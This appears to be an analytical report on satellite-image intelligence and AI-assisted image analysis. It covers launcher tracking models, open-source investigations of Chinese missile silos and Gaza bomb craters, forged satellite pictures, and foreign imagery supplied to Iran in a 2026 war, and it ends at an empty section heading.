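Counts of vehicles at known places can be useful even when the images are months apart. In September 2024, a commercial radar image showed 59 launchers for China's DF-26 missile parked at a Beijing factory. Another, taken on the night of 14 December, showed 26. Janes (2025), the defence publisher, inferred that China's Rocket Force had probably taken delivery of the other 33. The images show only that those vehicles left the parking area, but the lack of activity at the factory's other assembly areas supports the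 inference. More frequent images would have dated the departures more precisely but would have had little effect on the conclusion.

Aircraft counts need more care because the change that matters may be small. In the test by Chua and colleagues, GPT-4o's counts were off by about eight aircraft on average. That error is twice the normal variation at the airfield in the earlier example, so it would hide most real changes there. Counts from a detector tested at the same base in the same seasons are much safer to compare with a baseline.

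A build-up of forces usually involves several kinds of activity at once. BlackSky monitored about 100 vessels on China's coast and used AI to combine images taken from dawn to dusk. The images showed activity near military barges at a shipyard, amphibious vessels moving repeatedly between the water, the land and the barges, and civilian vehicle ferries operating nearby. The head of the US Geospatial Intelligence Foundation, an industry body, said that together these "suggested a military rehearsal, rather than isolated training." The example shows how AI can connect scattered sightings, but the industry chose to publicise this success, and SpaceNews cautions that details of such work can be scant or hard to prove. Measuring how reliable the method is would require knowing how many similar patterns turned out to be routine.

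Delay does little harm to this kind of warning. If a unit stays at a staging area for two weeks and a satellite takes one optical look a day, with the same 0.24 chance of success per look as before, the expected number of successful looks is 3.4 and the chance of at least one is over 97%. Long cloudy spells would lower that chance, but radar can cover them. Several units arriving together give more chances for detection, and an analyst who notices the first a day late may still have weeks to interpret what follows. Analysts cannot tell from the images whether the force has come for an exercise or an attack.

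### Models of tracking mobile missile launchers

Mobile missile launchers are the opposite case, because their crews move them to avoid being found. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Later research has asked whether radar satellites could follow a launcher from the moment it leaves its base. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the US think tank FPRI, treats the missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other. The results of each model below depend on how far the hiding side can respond in it.

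Li examined a system of 21 radar satellites that the United States was then planning, at an altitude of 1,000 km. Each satellite could detect an ordinary launcher up to 2,800 km away if the launcher was moving towards or away from the radar at more than 2.4 km/h. The launcher, modelled on China's DF-31, travelled at 20 km/h on standard roads. Each satellite could watch a place for about 13 minutes before the next took over, so in principle coverage was nearly continuous. Li found three ways the system would fail.

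First, objects beside the road block the radar beam. With a row of three-storey buildings 3 m away, the radar could detect the launcher only when the satellite was more than 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the radar could not work because the strong echo from the ground directly below overwhelms it. Li estimated the chance of detection at less than one in four beside the buildings, slightly more than one in four beside a 45-degree hillside, and almost zero on a tree-lined road.

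Radar also loses a launcher that turns and drives at right angles to the beam, because the launcher is then moving neither towards nor away from the radar. The loss lasts 36 to 100 seconds, during which the launcher can cover 200 to 560 m. The operator can pick it up again on an empty road, but if several vehicles emerge from a busy junction, the operator cannot tell which one to follow.

Flat panels around a vehicle can reduce its radar cross-section, a measure of how strong an echo it returns, by reflecting most of the radar energy away from the satellite. Li calculated how many satellites it would then take to provide the same coverage.

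| Radar cross-section | Detection range | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m² (ordinary launcher) | 2,800 km | 21 |
| 2 m² | 1,970 km | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 1,310 km | 200 |
| 0.01 m² (theoretical limit) | 1,033 km | 2,139 |

Li concluded that the planned system could not follow launchers continuously if China took simple countermeasures. The argument about blocked and confusing views still holds up well, because it depends on geometry and traffic. The cost argument is weaker now. A constellation of 2,000 satellites was hard to imagine in 2007, but by April 2024 SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites in orbit. Those satellites carry communications equipment, however, not large radars.

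Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office analysis of a 21-satellite system that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and operate over 20 years. The system could have taken radar images of a given area at 1 m resolution 20% to 40% of the time. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40% to 67% of the time. Taking the 1 m images 75% of the time would have required 88 satellites.

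In the 2021 MIT thesis *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald went further by simulating whole constellations many times with random variations. MacDonald modelled how the searcher's uncertainty about each launcher's location grew, then planned attacks on the resulting areas. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that cheap countermeasures, some already available, would defeat such a system, and judged radar satellites unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

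Small commercial radar satellites have changed the price since then. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of ICEYE's satellites at $5 million to $10 million each, but each one surveys only about a hundredth of the area per orbit that a satellite in the Congressional Budget Office's design would have covered. Matching the area covered by that design's 21 large satellites would take 2,100 small ones, at $10 billion to $21 billion before launch and operating costs. This comparison favors the small satellites because it doesn't consider whether their weaker radars could detect a slow vehicle. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could keep the Earth's surface under persistent watch.

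Identification may be a harder problem than detection. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in a vehicle outwardly identical to a common lorry, among hundreds of thousands of real ones. Sharper images would not help tell them apart. Machine learning could sort through huge numbers of images, but a state may keep its best decoys and disguises hidden in peacetime, so the searcher could not test the software against them before a war. Good results in peacetime are therefore weaker evidence that a tracking system would work in wartime.

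The United States is still working on moving-target radar in orbit. Li and Wu list the Space Force, the Air Force, Indo-Pacific Command and the National Reconnaissance Office among the organisations involved, and say that a successful system would put Chinese mobile missiles at risk. Their assessment is less confident than Li's 2007 conclusion, though the 2024 article does not model the countermeasures again.

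### Striking what the images show

Even a launcher under continuous watch can keep moving while a weapon is on its way. Li modelled this with a US submarine-launched missile that takes 14 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher moving at 20 km/h could reach anywhere within about 66 km², and two nuclear warheads would cover the roads in that area if they were of average density. The number of warheads needed rises with the square of the launcher's speed, to 8 at 40 km/h and 40 at 90 km/h, and doubles where roads are dense. For the 20 launchers Li assumed, the worst case required 1,600 warheads, just under the 1,632 of one type that the United States then had on its submarines. Li concluded that launchers whose starting positions were known could not survive by driving away, and that they would have to stay hidden.

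Fetter and Sankaran assume flight times of 20 to 40 minutes for long-range missiles. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could reach any point in an area of roughly 560 to 2,200 km². They estimate that at least several dozen warheads would be needed for each launcher that can choose between roads or drive off them. Conventional weapons destroy a much smaller area than nuclear warheads, so an attacker using them must know the target's position almost at the moment of impact.

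A satellite could send a target's new position to a missile in flight, but an opponent might jam the signal or divert the warhead. Fetter and Sankaran say that fear of such interference has kept the United States from fitting its nuclear-armed missiles to receive information after launch. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre after release, about ten minutes into the flight, so later corrections would be useless.

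## What open-source investigators have found, and what AI added

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence made from material that anyone can lawfully obtain, including commercial satellite images. Investigators without satellites of their own have had most of their success with things that stay in place, such as silos, bomb craters and burnt-out hangars. Missile launchers are harder to track because they can drive off between two satellite passes. Investigators publish their findings and often their methods, so outsiders can judge how much of the work an AI model did.

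### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

In 2021, researchers in the United States found three fields of missile silos under construction in northern China, with room for about 320 missiles. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) traces the clue to a short Chinese state media video of an exercise, which Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks nuclear arsenals, had used to locate a missile training area. Builders there had covered new silos with inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts in winter.

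Decker Eveleth then found the same kind of shelter near Yumen, in Gansu province. Eveleth had not yet started graduate school, according to Cipriani of the Middlebury Institute. *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021) reports that Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on China's arsenal, spent weeks studying commercial satellite photographs. In *Chinese ICBM Silos* (2021), Lewis and Eveleth describe 120 construction sites, each about 3 km from its nearest neighbour. They had good reason to think the shelters hid silos, because silo parts had lain in the open beside identical shelters at the training area, and earlier images of some Yumen sites showed a round pit before the shelter went up.

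Lewis and Eveleth searched Planet's 3 m images, which were sharp enough to show the domes. The most common dome covers about 4,125 square metres, or some 460 pixels at that resolution, compared with four for a lorry. Sharper images would have been a poor way to search because each one covered only about 30 square miles (78 km²), so covering Gansu alone would have taken roughly 5,500 of them. Lewis and Eveleth write that they could not have found the site without frequent images of wide areas.

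Other researchers soon found more domes. According to *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021), the Federation of American Scientists announced 110 silos near Hami on 26 July, and a US Air Force research institute reported at least 29 in Inner Mongolia in August. A detector could do this kind of search today, given a few pictures of domes, but a person would still have to know that a dome like those used over tennis courts might cover a missile silo when it appears in a desert.

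US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, quickly backed the findings, Korda writes. More confirmation came when the builders began taking the shelters down. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* reports that more than 40 shelters had been removed by late 2021, at least 29 of them at Yumen, revealing what looked like silo hatches underneath. A commercial radar image taken through one dome in July had shown little except the frame of its airlock.

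Investigators could not tell from the images how many missiles China would put in the silos, which matters for any treaty that counts missiles. Lewis strongly suspected a shell game, in which China would move a smaller number of missiles among many silos, while Eveleth was neutral. Reuters' *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (May 2026) later reported more than 80 launch pads near the Hami field.

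### Bomb craters in Gaza

The New York Times used a trained detector in its investigation of bombing in Gaza. Israel had told civilians in the north to move south for safety, and in late 2023 reporters wanted to know how many 2,000-pound bombs had fallen on the south. Ishaan Jhaveri, one of the reporters, explained the method in Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* (2024). The team uploaded satellite images to Picterra, a commercial platform, and marked craters by hand until the software could find others. Picterra also supplied the computing power, which many newsrooms lack.

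The detector flagged more than 1,600 possible craters. Seward said in the talk *AI news that's fit to print* that Times reporters reviewed every one and threw out shadows, water towers and craters from earlier wars. They then measured the rest and kept those about 40 feet (12 m) across or more. According to Jordan News, munitions experts told the Times that generally only 2,000-pound bombs leave craters that large in Gaza's light, sandy soil. Jhaveri (2025) later posted examples of rejected detections, with a 12 m circle drawn on the image to show which craters were too small.

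The Times reported 208 craters, some of them seen in drone footage. That is about 13% of the detector's candidates, but this figure isn't the detector's precision, because many of the rejected detections were real craters left by smaller bombs. Nobody measured its recall. The Times thought Israel had probably used more of the larger bombs than its reporters counted.

Malachy Browne, a senior producer on the team, has since given a larger number. In *New York Times's Malachy Browne on the Future of Visual Investigations*, an interview republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, he recalled more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs, as well as 1,600 others. The published figure of 208 is safer, since Seward gave the same number and Nieman Lab reported "over 200".

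Seward said the Times could not have told the story without machine learning. Jhaveri said only that doing it by hand would have taken so long that it would have delayed other work. A rough calculation supports Jhaveri's account. The Gaza Strip covers about 365 km², so one complete image with 0.5 m pixels would fill around 700 computer screens. At a minute a screen, a reporter could go through it in 12 hours. Repeating this for images from several dates, and marking every crater, might take a few people a week or two.

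Browne's team at The Times also worked with a computer vision company to trace the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in 2023 back across the Pacific to shortly after its launch. Automation made this investigation possible as well as faster, because a person could hardly have found the balloon by eye when it was tiny compared with the ocean and in a different place every day.

### Damage maps from radar

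Radar offers a way to map damage across a whole city, even under cloud. Each pixel of a radar image records the strength of the echo and its phase, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo returned. Korda describes how analysts compare images taken from the same flight path on different dates, a technique called coherent change detection. The usual measure is coherence:

γ = |Σ a_k b_k*| / √(Σ|a_k|² × Σ|b_k|²)

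Here a_k and b_k are the echoes from pixel k on the two dates, written as complex numbers, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over a small window of pixels. In a window of four pixels with equally strong echoes, γ is 1 if the phase has changed by the same amount in all four. If the phase is unchanged in three and has shifted by 180 degrees in the fourth, γ is 0.5. If the changes are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the terms cancel and γ is 0.

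An intact building returns nearly the same radar echo every time, so its coherence stays high. A collapse lowers coherence by rearranging the surfaces that reflect the radar. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites use 5.6 cm waves, so moving a surface 1.4 cm towards the satellite reverses the phase of its echo. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, two US-based researchers, used coherence in free Sentinel-1 images to map damage in Ukraine and Gaza, and news organisations published their maps.

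The basic method is a formula with a threshold and needs no trained model. Korda credits AI-enabled software and sharper commercial images with revealing changes as slight as a road disturbed by heavy vehicles.

Coherence also falls without any damage when crops grow, cars move or builders put up scaffolding, so the method works better in towns than in farmland. False alarms matter more when real cases are rare, as in the search for missile launchers. If a map marks 90% of damaged buildings and wrongly marks 1% of intact ones, 99% of its marks will be correct where half the buildings are damaged, but only 31% where one in 200 is. Its marks are therefore more reliable in most of Gaza than in Ukrainian towns far from the front.

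Sharp optical images can be used to check the radar map, or to replace it where the count is small enough. The New York Times used images from Planet to count more than 2,500 buildings destroyed in Gaza after the October 2025 ceasefire, according to Dezeen's *Over 2,500 buildings reportedly destroyed in Gaza by Israel since ceasefire*. Neither radar nor optical images show who destroyed a building or why. The Times attributed the demolitions to Israel.

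### Counting Iranian strikes on US bases

The US government has published little about the damage to its bases in the 2026 war with Iran, so journalists have used satellite images to tally it. In October, Reo, Magdy and Toropin (2026) reported the Associated Press (AP) count in *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*. Through August, more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or its allied militias had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with US equipment. The reporters verified the damage with satellite images from several suppliers and spoke to four regional officials who had seen it or been briefed on it. They also worked out that Iran hit early-warning radars first, then aircraft, then warehouses and troop housing.

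The Washington Post made an earlier count and published its method in detail. *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reproduces that account. Because US suppliers were withholding images of the region, the Post's reporters started with 128 pictures released by Iranian state-affiliated media. They confirmed the location of each and compared it with free Sentinel-2 images, and with sharp Planet images where they could get them. They verified 109 pictures and excluded 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. In a separate search of Planet's images, they found ten damaged structures that the Iranian pictures did not show. Two outside specialists then reviewed the analysis.

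| Count | Period | What the reporters counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | To 5 March | Strikes with damage visible from space | 12 |
| New York Times | To mid-March | Damaged US sites, including diplomatic ones | 17 |
| Washington Post | To 14 April | Damaged structures and equipment | 228 at 15 sites |
| Associated Press | Through August | Claimed strikes that damaged structures | More than 115 at 26 sites |

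The first two rows come from The Times of Israel's *At least 25 Iranian attacks have targeted US sites in Middle East*. The Post's total is twice AP's for a much shorter period, but the two do not conflict, since one strike can damage several buildings. The Post also counted cautiously, recording one structure where it had no sharp image of its own, even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several. AP's figure leaves out strikes that missed or were stopped by air defences, so it can't show what share of Iran's weapons got through.

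The checks worked best on large targets. At Sentinel-2's 10 m resolution, a 50 m by 30 m warehouse covers 15 pixels and a fire there leaves an obvious dark patch, while a satellite dish 10 m across fills only one pixel.

According to the reporters, people did the verifying in both counts. Bellingcat, an open-source investigative group, also worked by hand. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (2026), Vandermeersch matched a service member's photograph of a wrecked gym to a satellite picture, published by an Iranian news agency, that showed the same damage.

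### Which AI tools investigators use

Journalists who use AI on satellite images have mostly trained a detector to find one kind of object. In 2024, five of the 45 Pulitzer Prize finalists disclosed using AI, and Nieman Lab found that machine learning for investigative work was the most common use among them. The campaign group Global Witness combined machine learning with satellite data to trace the spread of illegal rare earth mines in Myanmar, according to GIJN. Briefly's *We're not going to do a chatbot anytime soon* reports that Ryan McNeill of Reuters has shown how his team can process decades of satellite images in minutes, and that the agency has used satellite analysis to cover the civil war in Sudan.

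The targets in these projects have a simple, repeated shape, such as a round crater. Browne says AI does less well on complex shapes with inconsistent features. Field headquarters, for example, can look very different from one another.

Vision-language models could remove the need for a trained detector, but in tests so far they have done better on the easier parts of an investigation. Bellingcat found in 2025 that some of OpenAI's models could locate travel photographs better than Google Lens, an image search tool. Such photographs contain shop signs, road markings and plants, which an overhead picture of a desert base lacks. The models that Lai and colleagues tested were much better at naming a type of military site than at inferring what a facility was for. The Yumen discovery depended on inferring the purpose of domes that a model could reasonably have called sports halls.

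### Mistakes and how investigators catch them

Investigators make mistakes with and without AI. Lewis and Eveleth first told reporters that construction at Yumen had begun after February 2021, then found from older images that they had missed its start in March 2020. The error made an already fast project look faster. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists also found grids of dots in China that resembled silo fields in coarse images but were windmills in sharper ones. They warned about confirmation bias, since anyone who has just found three silo fields will be inclined to see a fourth.

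The best-known failure involved the October 2023 explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza. Visual investigation teams at large newsrooms and independent groups reached conclusions that sometimes contradicted each other, and several issued amendments or editors' notes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can't trust our eyes*. They worked mainly from shaky videos, and their expertise did not make up for the weak evidence. Browne has seen people in major international newsrooms reach wrong conclusions because they did not fully understand the analysis.

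Some errors result from deliberate deception. Russia has painted outlines of bombers on runways, and both Russia and Ukraine have used inflatable and wooden tanks as decoys, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. An aircraft count from a single overhead image could include the painted bombers.

Investigators usually cross-check a finding against evidence that would not share the same error. After a missile hit the school in Minab, Browne's team located videos posted online within about half an hour of each other, which showed that the school and the neighbouring military site had been hit in the same wave of attacks. Satellite images showed that the strikes were precise. Together, this evidence pointed to a force that was already attacking military sites in the area, and the team later found evidence of US Tomahawk missiles.

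Governments sometimes release information that can be used to check an OSINT finding, but rarely an exact figure. Kristensen and Robert Norris, working mainly from documents, had estimated the US nuclear stockpile at 5,100 warheads when the Obama administration declassified the actual number, 5,113, in 2010.

### Forged satellite images

In March 2026 the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, published before-and-after pictures of what it called a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, explains how the German broadcaster DW exposed them. The "before" picture was genuine but showed a US naval base in Bahrain, and the "after" picture was AI-generated. The forger had used Google's Gemini, according to Ynetnews' *Not just missiles and jets*. One giveaway was a row of cars parked in identical positions in both pictures.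 Dawn reports that the pictures had by then drawn millions of views. Other satellite images showed that an Iranian attack had damaged the base in Bahrain, so readers who dismissed the fake might also have dismissed a true event.

Forgeries circulated in other conflicts too. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, an altered picture supposedly showed damage from a Pakistani strike on an Indian airbase. The imagery analyst Damien Symon exposed it by comparing it with recent images. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, in January 2026, news reports carried a picture with AI-generated smoke and fire. ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* reports that Vantor, which had photographed the airport the same day, could show that the picture was of a different airport.

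Editing can also hide things. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that squares of copied forest covered a Russian military site near St Petersburg on Yandex Maps, a Russian mapping service. The repeating trees revealed the edit, and other companies' images showed the buildings. An aerial photograph of a Dutch airbase that Kristensen bought in 2013 had also been edited, with trees, fields and invented roads replacing a weapons storage area. Neither edit needed AI. Strick points out that a less repetitive edit of the Russian site, perhaps made with generative AI, could have been harder to spot from the image alone.

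All these exposures relied on a second image from an independent source. Software that examines only the suspect picture is a weaker defence. Geoawesome, a trade blog, explains that a detector trained on crude fakes may learn only the flaws of one image generator and fail when forgers switch to another. Cropping or screenshotting a picture can also erase the traces of forgery.

To expose a fake, the second image has to be recent and sharp enough, and the 2026 restrictions on US images made such images scarcer just as fakes multiplied. The New York Times found more than 110 fake images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Free Sentinel-2 images could expose a fake burnt warehouse, but probably not a fake hole in a dish the size of one pixel.

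The Post's results are the best evidence on whether to trust pictures from an interested party. Its reporters found no sign of manipulation in any of the 128 Iranian pictures, and even if all 19 inconclusive ones were forged, the share would be 15%. The reporters would have lost most of their evidence if they had rejected everything from Iranian media, but they would have let in the *Tehran Times* fake if they had accepted pictures on an outlet's reputation. They had to check each picture, which takes far longer than making a false one. Newsrooms do not always manage this. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) acknowledge in *Fact check* that DW, which exposed the Bahrain forgery, had itself used AI-generated photographs from Iran.

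### Who can investigate now

So far AI has mainly sped up the work of people who could already investigate. People found the silo fields, the most important discovery of the period, by looking at pictures, and cheap daily images made this possible. The crater and balloon searches used AI, but a large newspaper ran both and had reporters to check the results, experts to consult and money for images. Korda, whose team trains newcomers, says analysts can take years to learn where to look and what to look for, and that images can cost more than individual researchers can afford.

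There is some evidence that the use of machine learning is spreading to more groups. Picterra let reporters train a detector without building their own computing system, and both newsrooms and a campaign group have used machine learning. Building a detector has also become much cheaper since 2023, because a coding agent can now produce one from a few dozen labelled images for tens of dollars. A small human rights group with access to sharp images could probably repeat the crater search today, but it would still have to check 1,600 candidates and know how large a crater a 2,000-pound bomb leaves in sand.

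## Iran's use of foreign satellite imagery in 2026

In the war that began in late February 2026, Iran hit US bases across the Middle East with missiles and drones, although its own military satellites took images too coarse to tell one aircraft from another. Journalists and officials have traced sharper images of those bases to China and Russia. This is the best-documented case of a state with weak satellites obtaining targeting intelligence from abroad. The evidence ranges from leaked contracts to remarks by unnamed officials, and is weakest on AI's role.

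### A satellite handed over in orbit

A Chinese rocket launched the TEE-01B satellite on 6 June 2024, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2024). *Beijing rocket maker launches third rocket in 10 days* (Zhao, 2024) describes three remote-sensing satellites in a sun-synchronous orbit about 545 km up. TEE-01B's declared purposes were civilian, such as farming, city mapping and disaster management, according to Duveiller (2026), writing for the French institute IFRI.

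In April 2026 the Financial Times reported, from leaked Iranian military documents, that the satellite belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's forces that runs its missiles. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). In September 2024 the Guards' Aerospace Force agreed to pay about 250 million yuan ($36.6 million) for control of the satellite, including its launch, technical support and data services. Earth Eye, the Chinese company that the article names as the builder, offers "in-orbit delivery", in which it launches a satellite from China and transfers it to a foreign customer. A second Chinese company, Emposat, provided software and a worldwide network of ground stations, so the Guards could direct the satellite from anywhere.

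TEE-01B has a resolution of roughly 0.5 m, compared with an estimated 5 m for Noor-3, the Guards' best satellite until then. A refuelling aircraft 40 m long spans about 8 pixels at 5 m and 80 at 0.5 m. The Space Review also lists Khayyam, a Russian-built Iranian satellite with a resolution of about 0.7 m, so Iran had another source of sharp images.

At an assumed $5 per square kilometre, buying a daily image of 100 km² around each of 20 bases would cost $3.65 million a year, a tenth of what the Guards paid for the satellite. But an image seller would know which bases the customer was watching and could refuse the order. The foreign ground stations were also valuable because they were harder to attack. Israel struck space facilities inside Iran during the war, but Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told the Financial Times that an attacker could not simply hit a Chinese station in another country.

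The leaked files include time-stamped lists of the places the satellite imaged. It photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March, and on 14 March President Trump confirmed that an attack had hit US aircraft there. The attack damaged five refuelling planes. The satellite also imaged sites in Jordan, Bahrain and Iraq around the time of attacks that the Guards claimed. The lists also include bases in Kuwait and Djibouti, a container port, a power and desalination plant and an aluminium smelter.

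Images taken before and after a strike suggest that the Guards were choosing targets and then checking the damage. Nicole Grajewski, an Iran specialist at Sciences Po, interpreted the files the same way. The files don't show who studied the images or whether anyone used them to aim a missile. A single satellite in this orbit can photograph a given base in daylight about once a day at best, so the Guards could not have used it to track moving targets.

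Earth Eye and Emposat did not respond to the Financial Times, and the Chinese embassy in Washington complained of "speculative and insinuative disinformation". China's government called the report untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. Nobody has publicly offered another explanation for the documents.

### MizarVision's labelled pictures

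On 26 February, two days before the war began, the Hangzhou company MizarVision publicly posted labelled images of F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base and early-warning aircraft at Prince Sultan, along with the positions of US carrier groups. Asia Times reports that the company owns no satellites. It buys images from Western and other suppliers and uses its own software to find military equipment and identify its type.

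According to Pekingnology, a newsletter that interviewed the company, images sharp enough to identify bases (about 0.3 m resolution) typically come from the US company Vantor. Searches for ships typically use images that cover a wider area, with pixels of 3 to 10 m. An aircraft carrier about 330 m long spans about 33 pixels even at 10 m per pixel, so a detector can find one in a coarse image of a large stretch of sea.

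Some of what MizarVision posted did not come from satellite images. International Business Times UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that the company followed a US patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the Arabian Sea. An imaging satellite passes over too quickly to do that, so the track probably came from signals the aircraft broadcast. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* likewise describes a platform that combines several kinds of data.

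The labelling was also an easier task than most military searches. Large aircraft on open concrete stand out, and an analyst already knows which airfields to check. Identifying the exact type of aircraft is harder, and general vision-language models often get it wrong. A detector trained on military aircraft should do better, especially if people correct its labels. bne IntelliNews' *China’s high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* reports that the trade magazine Aviation Week analysed one of the images before the first strike. MizarVision's performance is hard to judge because the press accounts give neither an error rate nor the share of labels that staff corrected.

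Who supplied the images is in dispute. A representative named Wang told Pekingnology that the sources included Western and Chinese companies but would not say which company supplied any particular picture. Vantor and Planet denied supplying them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). The US House Select Committee on China compared satellite orbits with pictures of one base and named Airbus as the most plausible source. That analysis shows which satellites could have taken a picture, but confirming the source would require a sales record or the original file.

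It is also uncertain whether Iran used the pictures. ABC News reported on 5 April that the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed the Guards were using MizarVision's data to refine strike plans, according to International Business Times UK. Early in the war, NDTV had found no confirmed evidence of this. According to Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, when the United States imposed sanctions in May, it accused Earth Eye of supplying images directly to Iran but MizarVision only of publishing images.

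The House committee stresses that MizarVision labelled the types of aircraft that an Iranian strike later destroyed. MizarVision had labelled early-warning aircraft at Prince Sultan in late February. Iran struck the base on 27 March, and pictures released two days later showed one of those aircraft damaged. Iran could have learned from a month-old image that the base hosted such aircraft, but not where they were parked on the day of the strike.

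### Russian surveys

Reports of Russian help came within days of the first strikes. In March, *Russia is aiding Iran's war effort*, a CNN article by Bertrand, Sciutto and colleagues, cited several people familiar with US intelligence who said Russia was giving Iran the locations of American troops, ships and aircraft. One of them said much of what Russia shared was satellite imagery.

According to a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that Reuters reviewed in April, Russian satellites made at least 24 surveys between 21 and 31 March, covering 46 sites in 11 countries, including bases, airports and oilfields (The Algemeiner, *Russia Supplies Iran With Cyber Support, Spy Imagery to Hone Attacks*, 2026; EA WorldView, 2026). Iran attacked military bases and headquarters within days of the surveys. A regional security official separately confirmed that Russia had imaged Prince Sultan Air Base days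 before the strike of 27 March.

Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in the charge, so outside corroboration matters. The US firm Kayhan Space found that Russian imaging satellites passed repeatedly over parts of the Gulf in the same period, according to StratNews Global, but a pass does not prove that the satellite took a picture. A strike soon after a survey is also weak evidence by itself, because Iran was attacking these bases throughout March and some strikes would have followed a survey by chance. A stronger test would compare strikes on the sites Russia surveyed with strikes on similar sites it did not survey, but the published summaries do not allow this comparison.

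Russia's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters, and Iran's foreign ministry did not comment. A White House spokeswoman said no outside support for Iran was affecting US operations, which leaves open whether Russia supplied the images. The CNN sources, the regional official and the Ukrainian assessment together make it likely that some Russian imagery reached Iran, though how much is unknown.

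### The strike on Muwaffaq Salti

On 17 July, Iranian ballistic missiles hit a housing compound at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding four. These were the first US military deaths since the April ceasefire. In September the Wall Street Journal, citing US officials, reported that Iran had obtained high-resolution pictures of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack. The officials called this the clearest evidence yet that Chinese support had led to American deaths, according to Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026).

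The officials did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. When senior US officials raised the matter with Beijing, Chinese officials rejected the allegation and demanded evidence. China's embassy said that its cooperation with Iran complied with international law, according to i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026).

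Some of the officials' account can be checked independently. Within three days of the attack, Iran released sharp images of damage in three parts of the base, and the Journal found damage to more than 20 structures in the same areas on coarser public images. Iran therefore did have sharp images taken after the strike. Their origin is less clear. TEE-01B could have taken them, and "Chinese sources" may refer to that satellite, a new purchase from another company, or another source.

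It is less clear how much the picture taken before the strike helped. TEE-01B had already photographed this base in March, and the housing compound would have been in the same place. A July picture could have confirmed that people were still living there, or shown new aircraft, which the officials said Iran was also trying to hit. Analysts and former officials told the Journal that the Chinese images were probably only one of Tehran's sources, alongside its own satellites, human informants and Russian intelligence.

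### The CNBC report on Chang Guang's AI

On 3 December 2026, CNBC reported that Chang Guang had used Nvidia chips to train an AI system that could identify military targets in satellite images. The private intelligence firm Tesari had found the documents behind the report, which Israel National News summarises in *Nvidia chips linked to Iranian satellite intelligence targeting US forces* (2026). The chips were A800s, which Nvidia was never allowed to sell to military customers in China but could sell to commercial ones until Washington restricted the chips in 2023. CNBC could not establish when Chang Guang got them. Nvidia said its shipments had complied with US rules, and Chang Guang did not respond.

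The system appears to be CGEarthEye, the model trained on 16 A800 chips that Yi and colleagues described in July 2025. No published document shows that CGEarthEye, or any other AI model, processed an image that Iran used in a strike. According to Stephen N R's *American chips, Iranian strikes* (2026), CNBC said it was unclear whether the model had analysed the images connected with the attacks. The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the available records.

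It is also unclear whether Chang Guang built the satellite. CNBC and Duveiller attribute TEE-01B to Chang Guang, but the Financial Times names Earth Eye as the manufacturer. If Earth Eye built the satellite alone, the model and the satellite have little in common beyond their country of origin. Chang Guang may still have helped Iran in another way. Washington accused it of supplying images directly, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that the company had given images to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen.

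The model could have played a part, but the dates do not prove that it did. Yi and colleagues published their paper 13 months after the launch and ten months after the Guards agreed to buy the satellite. The training images ran to the end of 2023, so the 150-day training could not have finished before the end of May 2024, a week before the launch. Iran is therefore very unlikely to have bought the satellite for this model, but the company could have supplied the model later as software, in time for the strikes of 2026.

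CNBC also describes a system for finding military targets, but the published tests covered only public benchmarks and construction cranes, though Yi and colleagues list "national security surveillance" among the uses of the company's satellites. Somebody would first have to supply labelled examples of refuelling aircraft or missile launchers before CGEarthEye could find them. Iran could have done the same without Chang Guang by starting from Meta's DINOv3, whose ban on military use would probably not have stopped the Guards.

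### How much a model could have saved

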